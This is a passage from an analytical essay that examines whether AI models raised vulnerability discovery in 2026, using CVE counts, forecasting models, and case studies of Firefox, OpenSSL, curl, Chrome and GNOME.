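Epoch AI chose its 21 organisations to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. This excludes VulnCheck, Patchstack and GitHub's advisories for other people's code, which removes most of the cataloguing changes described above. But the 21 include Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Linux, which cover four of the six issuers behind most of the growth in the full list, so a change of practice at one of them would still affect the series. Oracle has traditionally published in quarterly batches, including one in July, so its schedule may account for part of the rise from June to July.

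Later rescoring changed a comparison drawn from the same series. Epoch AI first reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then updated the ratio to a little more than three. June's count had hardly changed, but issuers and databases had kept scoring and amending old records, which raised the earlier record month from about 440 high and critical flaws to about 490. The 2026 counts will presumably rise in the same way, so the ratio may rise again. Comparing months from both years at the same age, for example using each month's count as it stood 90 days later, would avoid the problem, but it needs saved copies of the list.

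### Forecasting the level without AI

Comparing 2026 with 2025 assumes that the number of vulnerability records would otherwise have stayed the same, but it has been growing for a long time. Greig reported that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, submissions to NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. At that pace, the count for January to October would have risen from 39,638 in 2025 to about 51,300 in 2026. The rate ratio for 2026 is 1.7 against this baseline, compared with 2.3 against the 2025 count. Ordinary growth therefore accounts for nearly a quarter of the additional records.

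A proper forecast adds seasons, known breaks and a statement of uncertainty. A common form is:

log(*μ*) = level + trend × time + month effect + break effects

where *μ* is the expected number of records in a month. The month effect allows for quarterly releases and quiet holidays. A break effect switches on when something structural happens, such as the kernel becoming an issuer, and stays on afterwards. The logarithm makes growth proportional, so a 2% monthly rise remains 2% as the series gets larger.

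The actual count will scatter around *μ*. If records arrived independently, the scatter would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. CVE records arrive in batches, so they scatter far more. In Gamblin's data for early 2026 the average week had 1,085 records, which under a Poisson distribution implies a standard deviation of 33. The observed figure was 346. Growth during the four months explains some of that, but most of it must be batching. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed, and they often use the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter *k* for the scatter:

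variance = *μ* + *μ*²/*k*

Suppose the forecast for a month is 4,000 records and *k* is 50. The variance is 4,000 + 4,000²/50 = 324,000, which gives a standard deviation of 569 and a 95% prediction interval (the range in which a future count should fall with 95% probability) of roughly 2,900 to 5,100. The Poisson interval would be 3,880 to 4,120. A month with 5,000 records would look extraordinary under the Poisson model, although it is within the normal range for a series this variable.

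The choice between model families can affect forecast quality. In *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy modeled a different series: reported sightings of individual vulnerabilities, which are mostly zeros with occasional bursts. A standard seasonal model designed for smooth data sometimes predicted negative numbers of sightings, and models built for counts did better.

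Over a whole year, monthly scatter matters less than an error in the trend. The scatter largely averages out, so twelve months like the invented one would total 48,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,000. An error in the trend pushes every month in the same direction. If yearly growth is uncertain by 20 percentage points, that alone contributes a standard deviation of 9,600. Unforeseen breaks are worse still, because no past data describe them.

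A no-AI forecast should be trained only on months before AI tools contributed much. Ending the training data in 2023 would satisfy that, but the forecast would then have to extend three years ahead and would not account for the kernel becoming an issuer. Using data through the end of 2025 gives a tighter forecast, but one that includes whatever AI had already added. This baseline is higher than one without AI, so a comparison with it can capture only the effect of AI beyond its 2025 contribution.

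### FIRST's forecast for 2026

The best-known forecast comes from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of more than 800 such teams. In February, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 CVE records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, and considered 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible. Its model allowed for the structural change of 2017 and 2018.

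FIRST had a reason to widen its range. The 2025 count reached the upper limit of that year's forecast on the last day of the year, when ideally it would have been near the median. The final count was 49,972, and Computer Weekly still called the forecast "bang on". FIRST's new intervals have more room above the median than below because each limit is a factor of 1.98 away from the median of about 59,000 records.

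| Baseline for January to October 2026 | Records expected | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same months of 2025 | 39,638 | 2.3 |
| Same months of 2025 plus 29% | 51,300 | 1.7 |
| Ten twelfths of FIRST's median | 49,500 | 1.8 |
| Ten twelfths of FIRST's upper limit | 98,100 | 0.9 |

By the end of October the count was 1.8 times the median pace but still below the pace of the upper limit, which is 117,673 for the year. Staying under that limit would require fewer than 28,000 records in November and December together, and October alone had 16,949. If each of the last two months matches October, the year will end at about 123,600, just above the interval.

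The median forecast was far too low, and the year's count will probably end slightly above the upper limit. Even then, the implied rate ratio for the year would be 2.1, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.05 to 4.1. With a forecast this uncertain, we can barely distinguish a doubling from no effect. Oddly, FIRST also described its forecast for later years as continued growth, although the medians for 2027 and 2028 (51,018 and 53,289) were lower than the 2026 median.

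In May, Gamblin reported that records were running 46% above FIRST's February forecast, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeated the figure in July. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, used a yearly forecast of 43,757 and did not explain why it differs from the median of 59,427 in FIRST's release. The 20,293 records from January to April were about 2% above a third of 59,427, or about 8% above the forecast for those months if the yearly total is spread as in Gamblin's table. FIRST's published median was therefore still close to the actual count in April, and the large error came later.

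The revised forecasts did worse than the original interval. Gamblin's new model, trained on data up to April 2026, predicted about 65,600 records for the year and 5,784 for October, but the actual October number was nearly three times that. According to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, the count had passed the revised yearly total in September. Gamblin had warned that his model assumed existing publication patterns would continue. The model also could not serve as a no-AI baseline, because its training data included the first months of the surge.

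### Competing explanations for the excess

Of the possible explanations, easier and faster publication has the most direct evidence up to April, from the records of GitHub and VulnCheck. Shorter embargoes may have contributed later. GNOME (2026), which makes a Linux desktop, moved to a 30-day deadline for flaws reported from August onward, and noted that the Linux kernel immediately disclosed reports that seemed AI-generated. Such changes can raise the count for only a few months.

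Another possible explanation for the increase is that there is more code. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, noted that AI software has its own flaws and that AI-written code varies in quality. OpenClaw, a popular AI project, had more than 200 CVE records in the second quarter of 2026, which is a lot for one project but small compared with an increase of 50,000 records. New code also cannot explain why finders were reporting more flaws that had been in software for a decade or longer.

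The evidence that more people were searching is stronger. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the credits of records from January to October 2026, against 3,987 a year earlier. Finders whom no earlier record had credited received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Lbath and colleagues checked for earlier credits back to 2018. Fewer names should appear new as that history lengthens, so the longer history doesn't explain the rise to 70%. Some of the newcomers may be known people under another spelling, and only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder.

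The number of finders grew by a factor of 2.6 and the number of records crediting a finder by a factor of 2.1, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records than before. The increase in records therefore looks like the result of more effort rather than a higher yield per finder. Epoch AI also acknowledges that greater interest in looking for bugs may have caused part of the spike.

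An influx of newcomers can be a rival to the AI explanation or part of it, depending on the question. Many may have started looking for bugs because a model made it possible for them, in which case an estimate of AI's total effect on vulnerability reporting should include their finds. A test of whether an AI system finds more bugs per day than a skilled person should exclude them, because many new searchers would raise the total even if each found very little.

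People close to the reports mostly think AI is the main cause. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI search. GNOME had 13 CVE records for flaws reported in 2023 and 141 for flaws reported in the first nine months of 2026. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked GNOME's vulnerabilities, calls AI the primary cause in the October 2026 GNOME blog post *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, but adds that maintainers had also become better at flagging security issues to him.

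Catanzaro's testimony is valuable because he read the reports himself. It also shows how much one person's habits can affect a public series. GNOME's records existed only because he requested them, and he has stopped tracking new reports, so he expects the number to fall drastically. That fall would not be evidence that GNOME has fewer vulnerabilities left to find. He also reports that developers of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, made many more security fixes in 2026, but the number of CVE records for WebKit's own code did not rise because Apple seldom creates them for flaws that its developers find.

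Credits in the records do not show how much AI contributed. Lbath and colleagues counted a record as an AI find if its credit, or a list from a lab or vendor, named an AI system or its operator. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026, and account for only about 4% of the increase over 2025. Bressers' "majority" could still be right, since most records name no tool, and Catanzaro remarked in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that reporters rarely disclose their use of AI. But the public records provide no evidence for the other 46 or more percentage points of the increase that a majority would require.

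That small share may have held steady for several reasons. If AI tools had produced nearly all the growth during 2026, and finders had credited them as often in October as in January, the share should have risen with the total. Perhaps AI was already behind most finds by January, or finders became less likely to mention it. Human and AI finds may also have grown at a similar pace.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool that found each flaw. That would replace the lower bound with a count of the flaws AI found, but not show how much AI increased the number reported, because people would have reported some of those flaws anyway. Estimating that increase requires a comparison group, such as the firms without early access to Mythos that Mosk used, and a worldwide total doesn't provide one.

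## Discovery before and after AI in single projects

A single project's history avoids some of the problems with worldwide totals. The same few people decide each year what counts as a vulnerability, so a new issuer elsewhere cannot affect the count. But those people may change how they work in the same month that a new model arrives.

Firefox's security fixes are unusually well documented, because Mozilla published a monthly count covering all sources and severities. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, copied the numbers from Mozilla's chart, which ends in April 2026.

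| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 26 | 19 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 61 | 76 | 423 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Mozilla says it made 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025. The monthly average was 21.5, with a standard deviation of 4.2, close to the 4.6 expected from a Poisson distribution. The monthly counts therefore lack the heavy scatter of the full CVE list. If nothing had changed, a month with more than 35 fixes should have occurred about once in thirty years.

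### Splitting up April

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* divides the 423 fixes into 271 Mythos finds in Firefox 150, 41 external reports, and 111 other internal finds. Mozilla split the 111 only "roughly in third", so the three figures of 37 below are approximate.

| Source of the find | Fixes in April | Divided by the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 12.6 |
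| Mythos, fixed in other releases | 37 | 1.7 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's search system | 37 | 1.7 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | 37 | 1.7 |
| External reports | 41 | 1.9 |
| All sources | 423 | 19.7 |

The rate ratio is 19.7 for the total and 12.6 for Mythos alone, or 14.3 including its finds fixed in other releases. The Mythos figures divide one source's finds by everybody's finds in 2025, so they mean that Mythos supplied more than a year's worth of fixes at the 2025 pace.

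The 19.7 ratio is a fair measure of how much the number of fixes rose, but a poor estimate of how much Mythos contributed. Without the roughly 308 bugs Mythos found, April would still have had about 115 fixes, which is 5.3 times the 2025 average. April's actual total of 423 is 3.7 times that number. Even 3.7 probably overstates Mythos's contribution, since Mozilla's other methods would have caught some of the same bugs.

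The ratio for high-severity flaws is less certain because the 2025 baseline has to be inferred. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger the flaw, and "moderate" means that the victim would also have to do something unusual. Anthropic wrote that 14 high-severity flaws were "almost a fifth" of those fixed in 2025. If "almost a fifth" means 18% to 20%, the year's total was between 70 and 78, or about six a month, and the ratio for Mythos is about 30.

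That is likely an overestimate, because Anthropic's yearly total and Mozilla's 180 seem to count different things, as explained below. If all 258 fixes of 2025, an average of 21.5 a month, were high severity, the ratio would be at its lower limit of 180 ÷ 21.5 = 8.4. The published figures are compatible with any ratio from about 8 to 31 for the Mythos finds in Firefox 150 alone.

Mozilla usually rates a bug by its symptoms, without building a working attack. For example, if AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, reports an error, the developers assume that an attacker might be able to exploit it. The ratings therefore overstate the number of truly dangerous flaws, but this should not distort the ratio much if the developers rated the bugs of 2025 in the same way.

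### Why March is a poor baseline

Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* reports that the count was five times the previous month's total and nearly 20 times the 2025 average. The increase over the previous month is much smaller because AI was already finding Firefox bugs in March. In February, Anthropic had sent Mozilla a set of flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Mozilla then built its own search system, first using the same model. Schneier quotes Mozilla as saying its team had worked "around the clock" with frontier models since February.

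| Baseline | Fixes per month | Ratio for April's 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2025 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Highest month of 2025 | 31 | 13.6 |
| January 2026 | 25 | 16.9 |
| February 2026 | 61 | 6.9 |
| March 2026 | 76 | 5.6 |

A baseline for measuring what AI did for Firefox should end in January at the latest. March is a reasonable baseline for the narrower question of how much better April was than a month with an earlier model and an earlier version of the search system. That comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from Mythos, because Mozilla was also improving the search system.

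The chart dates each bug by the month its fix shipped, so some of April's fixes may be for bugs that Mozilla found in March or earlier. Averaging February, March and April gives 187 fixes a month, or 8.7 times the 2025 level. That average is less sensitive to the timing of one big release, but it mixes the weeks before Mythos with the weeks after.

### Many bugs under one identifier

The figure of 271 does not match the number of CVE records. Mozilla's (2026) security advisory for Firefox 150 lists only 43 CVE identifiers. Forty describe individual flaws, and the other three are bundles, each with a general title such as "Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150". Mozilla used to put bugs found by its own staff into bundles like these, while outside reporters usually got an identifier for each flaw.

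The three bundles contain 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. The total is more than 271 because the bundles also include bugs that Mozilla found through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. If each of the 40 remaining identifiers covers one bug, Firefox 150 fixed 356 bugs under 43 identifiers.

The credits are even more misleading than the count, because someone who counted AI finds by credit alone would get three for the whole release. Those three individual entries credit Anthropic researchers using Claude, but the bugs came from an earlier effort and are not among the 271. The bundles credit Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team and don't name a model.

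*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) announced that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each internally found memory-safety bug, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules. Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September. Because of these two changes, comparing releases can mislead. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 167 security patches in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

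| | Firefox 150 (April) | Firefox 159 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifiers | 43 | 167 |
| Bugs fixed | 356 | at least 167 |
| Typical interval between versions | 4 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Bugs fixed per week | 89 | at least 84 |

Firefox fixed almost four times as many flaws in the later release if each identifier counts as one flaw, but it may have fixed fewer than half as many if each bug is counted separately. The number of bugs fixed per week is about the same for the two releases. The count is given as "at least" because some identifiers in Firefox 159 may still have covered several bugs. The two-week interval is an average over the five versions released between 18 August and 27 October.

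The remedy is to count the bugs found before and after the project began using AI, and divide each count by the length of its period. This is possible for Firefox because Mozilla's public advisory repository lists the bugs under each identifier. It is not possible for every vendor because, as Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, vendors need not assign identifiers to flaws they find internally.

### "Almost a fifth" of a year in two weeks

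The Opus 4.6 result from earlier in the year shows how a short search can look different depending on the baseline. Anthropic first tested whether the model could find known flaws in earlier versions of Firefox. Since the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, the company then had it look for new ones in the current version, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages. The search covered nearly 6,000 source files and led to 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, 22 of these received CVE identifiers, and 14 of those were high severity. The other 90 were ordinary bugs, including some of a kind that fuzzers usually find.

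Anthropic says that finding the 22 flaws took two weeks. A year has 26 two-week periods, so finding a fifth of a year's high-severity flaws in two weeks is about five times the average pace. Across all severities, 22 is only 2.2 times the average two-week total, because Mozilla's 258 fixes in 2025 work out to 9.9 every two weeks.

The gap between 5 and 2.2 is partly due to a difference in units. Anthropic also says that 22 was more than the number of vulnerabilities reported in any month of 2025, but Mozilla's chart shows three months above 22 and another with exactly 22. Anthropic was therefore counting something else, probably CVE identifiers, with each bundle counted once. That would favour an outside finder, because the same 22 bugs, if found by Mozilla's own engineers, might have gone into one or two bundles and added only one or two to the total. The 2.2 has a smaller problem, since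 it uses the date of discovery on one side of the comparison and the date of the fix on the other.

Even once the units match, a two-week search needs a baseline. The easiest choice is an average two weeks of 2025, but that represents everyone's routine work on a browser, much of which consisted of looking at the same code again. A more demanding baseline would be a skilled human team with two uninterrupted weeks, a fresh approach and free choice of where to look. Such a team would presumably beat the average too, and a baseline built from past human audits would show by how much.

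Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. Two weeks could mean one model running on one machine or thousands of copies running at once, and the figure excludes the time Anthropic spent preparing the tests and Mozilla spent checking the reports. Multiplying the result by 26 would not give a sound forecast for the year, because this was a first sweep. The dates are also unclear, since The Hacker News (2026) places the search in January, while Anthropic's chart shows the finds in February.

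### What changed at Mozilla besides the model

Mozilla's work in these months involved many people as well as a model. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* that its engineers "did mobilize as sort of an incident response" when Anthropic's first reports arrived. By May, more than 100 people had contributed code to the wider effort. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, advised other teams that they "may need to reprioritize everything else", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on 22 April.

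The chart counts fixes, so a company that assigned 100 people to security fixes could clear a backlog of old reports and show a jump without finding anything new. But according to Mozilla's breakdown, about 308 of the April fixes were for bugs that Mythos had found. A backlog could account for only part of the other 115.

The tools also changed. Mozilla had used older models to read its code for flaws, but too many of their reports were false. The new system lets a model write and run tests, and discards any suspected bug that doesn't make Firefox misbehave. Mozilla built this on its existing fuzzing equipment, ran many copies in parallel, and added steps to remove duplicates and send bugs to the right engineers. It credits both the better models and the better system. When the model looked for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code that handles web pages, Mozilla let it alter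 the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken over that part. Mozilla's bounty for human researchers has similar rules, so the test was not easier for the model in that respect.

Davi Ottenheimer, the president of a security consultancy, objected that Mozilla had not shown what Mythos could find that cheaper models or existing tools could not. According to Security Boulevard, he ran two cheaper Anthropic models in his own system and found eight vulnerabilities, including two that matched Mythos finds, in two minutes for 75 cents. His test is far too small to show that the cheaper models would have found most of the 271, but his complaint about the missing comparison is fair. Mozilla says that other models in its system produced about 37 of April's fixes, but to compare them with Mythos, one would also need to know how long each model ran and on which code.

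External reports also rose, and the 41 fixed in April were nearly twice the 2025 average for *all* sources. They can't serve as a baseline without AI, however, because outsiders have AI tools too. For example, Mozilla (2026) credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting flaws in its August advisory for Firefox 154.

By November the choice of baseline mattered even more. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that Mozilla had rated all 81 of the new OpenAI model's finds high severity. That is more than a year's worth at the 2025 rate of about six a month, but less than half of the 180 that Mythos contributed to a single release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known issues to be more severe than previously reported. Re-rating old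 bugs in this way can raise the number of high-severity flaws without any new discoveries.

### OpenSSL: a large share of a small number

The claim for OpenSSL is about the share of vulnerabilities that AI found, rather than the rate of discovery. The library's release of 27 January 2026 disclosed twelve new vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an announcement by Aisle, which says its AI system found all twelve. Ten had identifiers from 2025 and two from 2026. The ten, plus three from an earlier release, gave Aisle 13 of the 14 OpenSSL identifiers assigned in 2025.

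Aisle's share of thirteen out of fourteen is striking, but it could come about in two different ways. In this invented example, its share is the same in both.

| | Earlier year, all finders | 2025, Aisle | 2025, others | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds to human finds | 2 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| AI replaces human finds | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Distinguishing these cases requires OpenSSL's totals for several earlier years, because a total of around a dozen varies a good deal by chance. Aisle's statement does not include those totals. The share does show that other finders contributed almost nothing to the official count in 2025. They may have looked less, looked and found nothing, or reported the same flaws too late.

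The dates can be misleading here too. By identifier, 14 vulnerabilities belong to 2025. By release date, ten of those move to 2026, which leaves four in 2025 and puts twelve on a single day in January. Aisle had found those twelve over the autumn and winter, so dividing them by one month or one day would not give a meaningful discovery rate.

The evidence that people had missed these flaws is stronger. Three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, in code that others had audited and fuzzed for many years. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve high severity, and NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10. The AI system was one change, and another was that a company with a product to demonstrate spent months on this one library. In five of the twelve cases, OpenSSL accepted a patch that Aisle's system had proposed.

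### curl: more reports, and more of them valid

Curl's record is valuable because Stenberg has published its ups and downs for years, including reports that came to nothing. For a project that receives reports from outside, the number of confirmed finds is:

confirmed finds = reports × share confirmed

The number of reports and the share confirmed have both risen since 2025, when many reports were worthless AI-generated text that Stenberg called "slop". The share confirmed has since recovered to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a 2026 post by Stenberg. Willison (2026) quoted him saying on 26 May that reports had doubled since 2025, to more than one a day. If the share confirmed had been 5% in 2025, for instance, it would have tripled, and confirmed finds would have risen sixfold while reports only doubled.

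One report a day, with 15% to 16% confirmed, gives 55 to 58 vulnerabilities a year, reasonably close to the nearly 50 CVE records that Stenberg expected for 2026. As a baseline, Aisle reports that curl's bug bounty produced 81 discoveries in seven years, or 11.6 a year. Dividing 50 by 11.6 gives a rate ratio of about 4.3. This ratio is somewhat too high if the project also confirmed flaws reported outside the bounty, because the 81 would exclude them.

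The rules for reporting changed several times while this was going on.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened or may happen to the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Bounty closes and reports move from the HackerOne platform to GitHub | Reports fell at first |
| March | Reports move back to HackerOne | Volume doubled again |
| 14 October | Release comes out a few weeks early because of one significant flaw | 22 vulnerabilities become public sooner |
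| 26 October | Low- and medium-severity reports go to public GitHub issues | A count from HackerOne alone would fall |

In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg (2026) noted the first drop but thought it was too early to say whether it would last. His blog posts *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* describe the October changes.

These causes are hard to separate because Stenberg dates the start of the "high quality chaos" to about March, when curl returned to HackerOne. The return could have brought back reporters who had stayed away, but it is less clear why it would have made their reports better. Closing the bounty may have raised the share of reports confirmed by discouraging people who sent slop in the hope of a reward. It also removed a reason for serious researchers to look at curl, so bigger rewards cannot explain why the number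 of valid reports rose.

Curl also had more concentrated attention than before, which is a reason for caution when comparing a two-week search with a yearly average. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on its code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026) wrote about the list in an email on 12 June, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. He had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier, so the engineer's week accounted for at most one of the five new ones.

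Curl's counts vary widely because weekly numbers are small and some findings arrive in large batches. In the week to 11 April, Stenberg (2026) received seven reports, of which one was confirmed. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a later automated email from Anthropic that listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. At a rate of one report a day, the 45 would equal more than a month of reports if counted separately, but only one day's worth if the email counted as a single report. The scanner rated 44 of them low severity. A baseline for curl should therefore use confirmed vulnerabilities, cover several releases and show the low-severity ones separately.

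### Chrome and Microsoft

Chrome's CVE count rose sharply, but the cause is uncertain. Chrome's issuer published 252 CVE records in the first four months of 2026, 4.8 times the 52 from the same months of 2025. Gamblin attributed the rise to more frequent disclosure. Arghire reported that by late October a single Chrome update fixed 52 bugs, four of them critical, which equals the number of CVE records from the first four months of 2025.

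Mozilla points out that some browser makers have not created identifiers for bugs their own staff found. Ending such a policy would raise the count even if no more bugs were found. To use Chrome as evidence about discovery, an analyst would need to separate external reports from internal finds and check that Google published both kinds in both years. External reports would be the more consistent series, but they would exclude bugs found by the AI tools Google uses internally.

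Microsoft's position is even less clear. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) lists it with Apple, Google, Mozilla and Oracle among companies that were fixing near-record numbers of bugs, releasing patches faster, or both. A near-record month is one that the company has roughly matched before, so it is a much weaker sign of change than Firefox's April, which had nearly fourteen times as many fixes as the highest month of the year before. However, Microsoft was one of the six issuers behind most of the growth in CVE records. Its monthly patch schedule also makes its counts easier to compare over time than those of a browser whose release cycle has just changed.

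### Were these projects picked because they jumped?

Firefox and OpenSSL are famous partly because the results were impressive. An AI company that searches hundreds of projects will naturally write about the ones where it found the most. This selection makes the typical effect look larger than it is, even if every number in the announcement is correct.

Part of the exaggeration comes from chance. Suppose a thousand projects each average 21.5 fixes a month and nothing about them changes. In any given month, a few will have 35 or more by luck. If someone compares the highest one with its own average, that project will seem to have improved greatly, but the next month it will probably be back near 21.5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a new tool look effective when it did nothing.

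The table below gives a rough estimate of how large a jump luck could produce. It assumes that finds follow a Poisson distribution and shows the typical result for the luckiest of a thousand unchanged projects.

| Project and period | Baseline | Luckiest of 1,000 unchanged projects | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, one month | 21.5 | 38 | 423 |
| Chrome, four months | 52 | 77 | 252 |
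| curl, one year | 11.6 | 24 | nearly 50 (forecast) |

All three are far beyond the luckiest case. The result depends on the assumption about scatter, which fits Firefox well but may not fit Chrome, whose records tend to appear in batches. It also depends on using long enough periods. A project that averages one find a month would reach five or six in the luckiest of a thousand cases, so a fivefold jump in one month at a small project may be just luck.

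Firefox's numbers have stayed high, which is another sign that this is not regression to the mean. Firefox 159 alone brought October's total to at least 167 fixes, 7.8 times the monthly average for 2025. Chance variation in April would not explain a count that high six months later.

Selection involves more than chance, because some projects suit a given AI system better than others. For instance, they may be written in a language where memory errors are common and easy to verify. If companies showcase those projects, the jumps are real but not typical. Anthropic's wider open-source scan had produced fewer than 38 candidates per project by November, most of them unchecked. Firefox is much bigger than most of the projects in that scan, so it probably has more bugs, but an average codebase is unlikely to yield the 271 found in Firefox.

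Mozilla says Firefox was "not selected at random". Anthropic chose it because developers had tested it so thoroughly that new flaws ought to be hard to find. Choosing a difficult target before the search should, if anything, lower the number of finds. But Anthropic approached Mozilla only once it had results to show, and a disappointing search might have received less publicity. The curl result helps check for this bias, because Stenberg reported it even though Mythos had found only one confirmed vulnerability.

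The best argument against selection bias is that a browser, a data-transfer library and the GNOME desktop, which have separate code and maintainers, have all seen jumps well outside their past variation. GNOME's count of CVE records had risen more than tenfold since 2023. According to Daily.dev's summary, Stenberg also found the same trend at dozens of open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, git and Django, through a poll on the social network Mastodon. Overwhelmed maintainers may have been more likely to answer the poll, but no AI company selected the respondents.

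I find this reply convincing against luck, and mostly convincing against showcasing.

The rise in bug counts across these projects does not establish its cause. The same models, the same publicity and many of the same new searchers reached all the projects within a few months of each other, so they are not independent tests of AI's effect. A surge of human interest in bug-hunting would also have raised the counts everywhere at once. Mozilla's breakdown of Firefox bugs by source shows that such interest cannot account for most of April's rise there, but Curl, Chrome and GNOME have no comparable breakdown.

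## How many flaws are left: density, age and depletion

Whether the jumps at Firefox, curl and GNOME will last depends partly on how many flaws are still in the code. Readers can't tell this from the number of vulnerabilities announced. Suppose an AI system finds 200 in a project. If the code held 250, the search has found most of them, and another search with the same method will find few. If it held 20,000, the search has found 1%, and another one should find nearly 200 more.

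The value of the 200 finds also depends on how many undiscovered flaws the code held. Other people searching it would probably have found many of the same flaws if there were only 250, but they and any attackers would mostly have found different ones if there were 20,000. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so analysts estimate their number from the size of the code, the pace of past finds, the age of the flaws that turn up, or how often separate finders report the same flaw (a method called capture-recapture).

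### Estimating from the size of the code

Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. A project with 2 million lines and 30 known vulnerabilities has a density of 30 ÷ 2,000 = 0.015. To guess how many flaws remain in it, an analyst can borrow a density from similar software:

estimated stock = density × thousands of lines

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and 1,630 in Firefox. They traced each one to the release that introduced it, then counted how many were in the code on a given date but had no patch until later. The average was 0.0039 per thousand lines of code for OpenBSD and 0.046 for Firefox. At those densities, a project of 2 million lines would have about 8 undiscovered flaws if it resembled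 OpenBSD and about 92 if it resembled Firefox.

Another approach is to estimate the number of bugs of all kinds, then the share that are vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* cites an estimate of 3 to 6 defects per thousand lines of well-written code, which would mean 6,000 to 12,000 defects in this project. If 1% of them were vulnerabilities, there would be 60 to 120, and if 5% were, there would be 300 to 600. The right percentage is unknown, so estimates based on density alone range from 8 to 600 vulnerabilities.

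The low end of that range is the least trustworthy, because a density based on known flaws leaves out those that nobody has found yet. Ozment and Schechter's data on OpenBSD show the known density of the same code rising as people kept looking:

| OpenBSD version | Lines added or changed | Density after four years | Density in November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (all code at the start) | 10.14 million | 0.0058 | 0.0086 |
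| 2.4 | 0.42 million | 0.0214 | 0.0330 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 million | 0.0143 | 0.0218 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 million | 0.0076 | 0.0086 |

The density of known vulnerabilities in the oldest code rose by almost half between the two counts. Version 2.4 has the highest density, but it also introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and people looking for vulnerabilities are drawn to security code. Firefox's density is twelve times OpenBSD's, but Shi and colleagues point out that more people use Firefox, so more people may have searched it.

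A low count of known vulnerabilities can be misleading, as OpenSSL shows. The project received far more attention after researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014, a flaw in the library that let attackers read the memory of web servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. It concludes that a project may have few known vulnerabilities only because it puts little effort into finding them. A decade after those fixes, Aisle's system found remaining flaws that dated from 1998 to 2000.

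### Fitting a curve to past finds

The pace of discovery might be more informative than the total. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) defines a vulnerability discovery model as a function that gives the cumulative number of vulnerabilities found by a given time. The simplest model is a straight line, which never levels off and so implies no limit to the number of vulnerabilities.

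The best-known model that does level off is the logistic model of Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya. Malaiya, in *Quantitative Security*, gives it in two forms, one for the rate of discovery and one for the running total:

d*y*/d*t* = *A* × *y* × (*B* − *y*)

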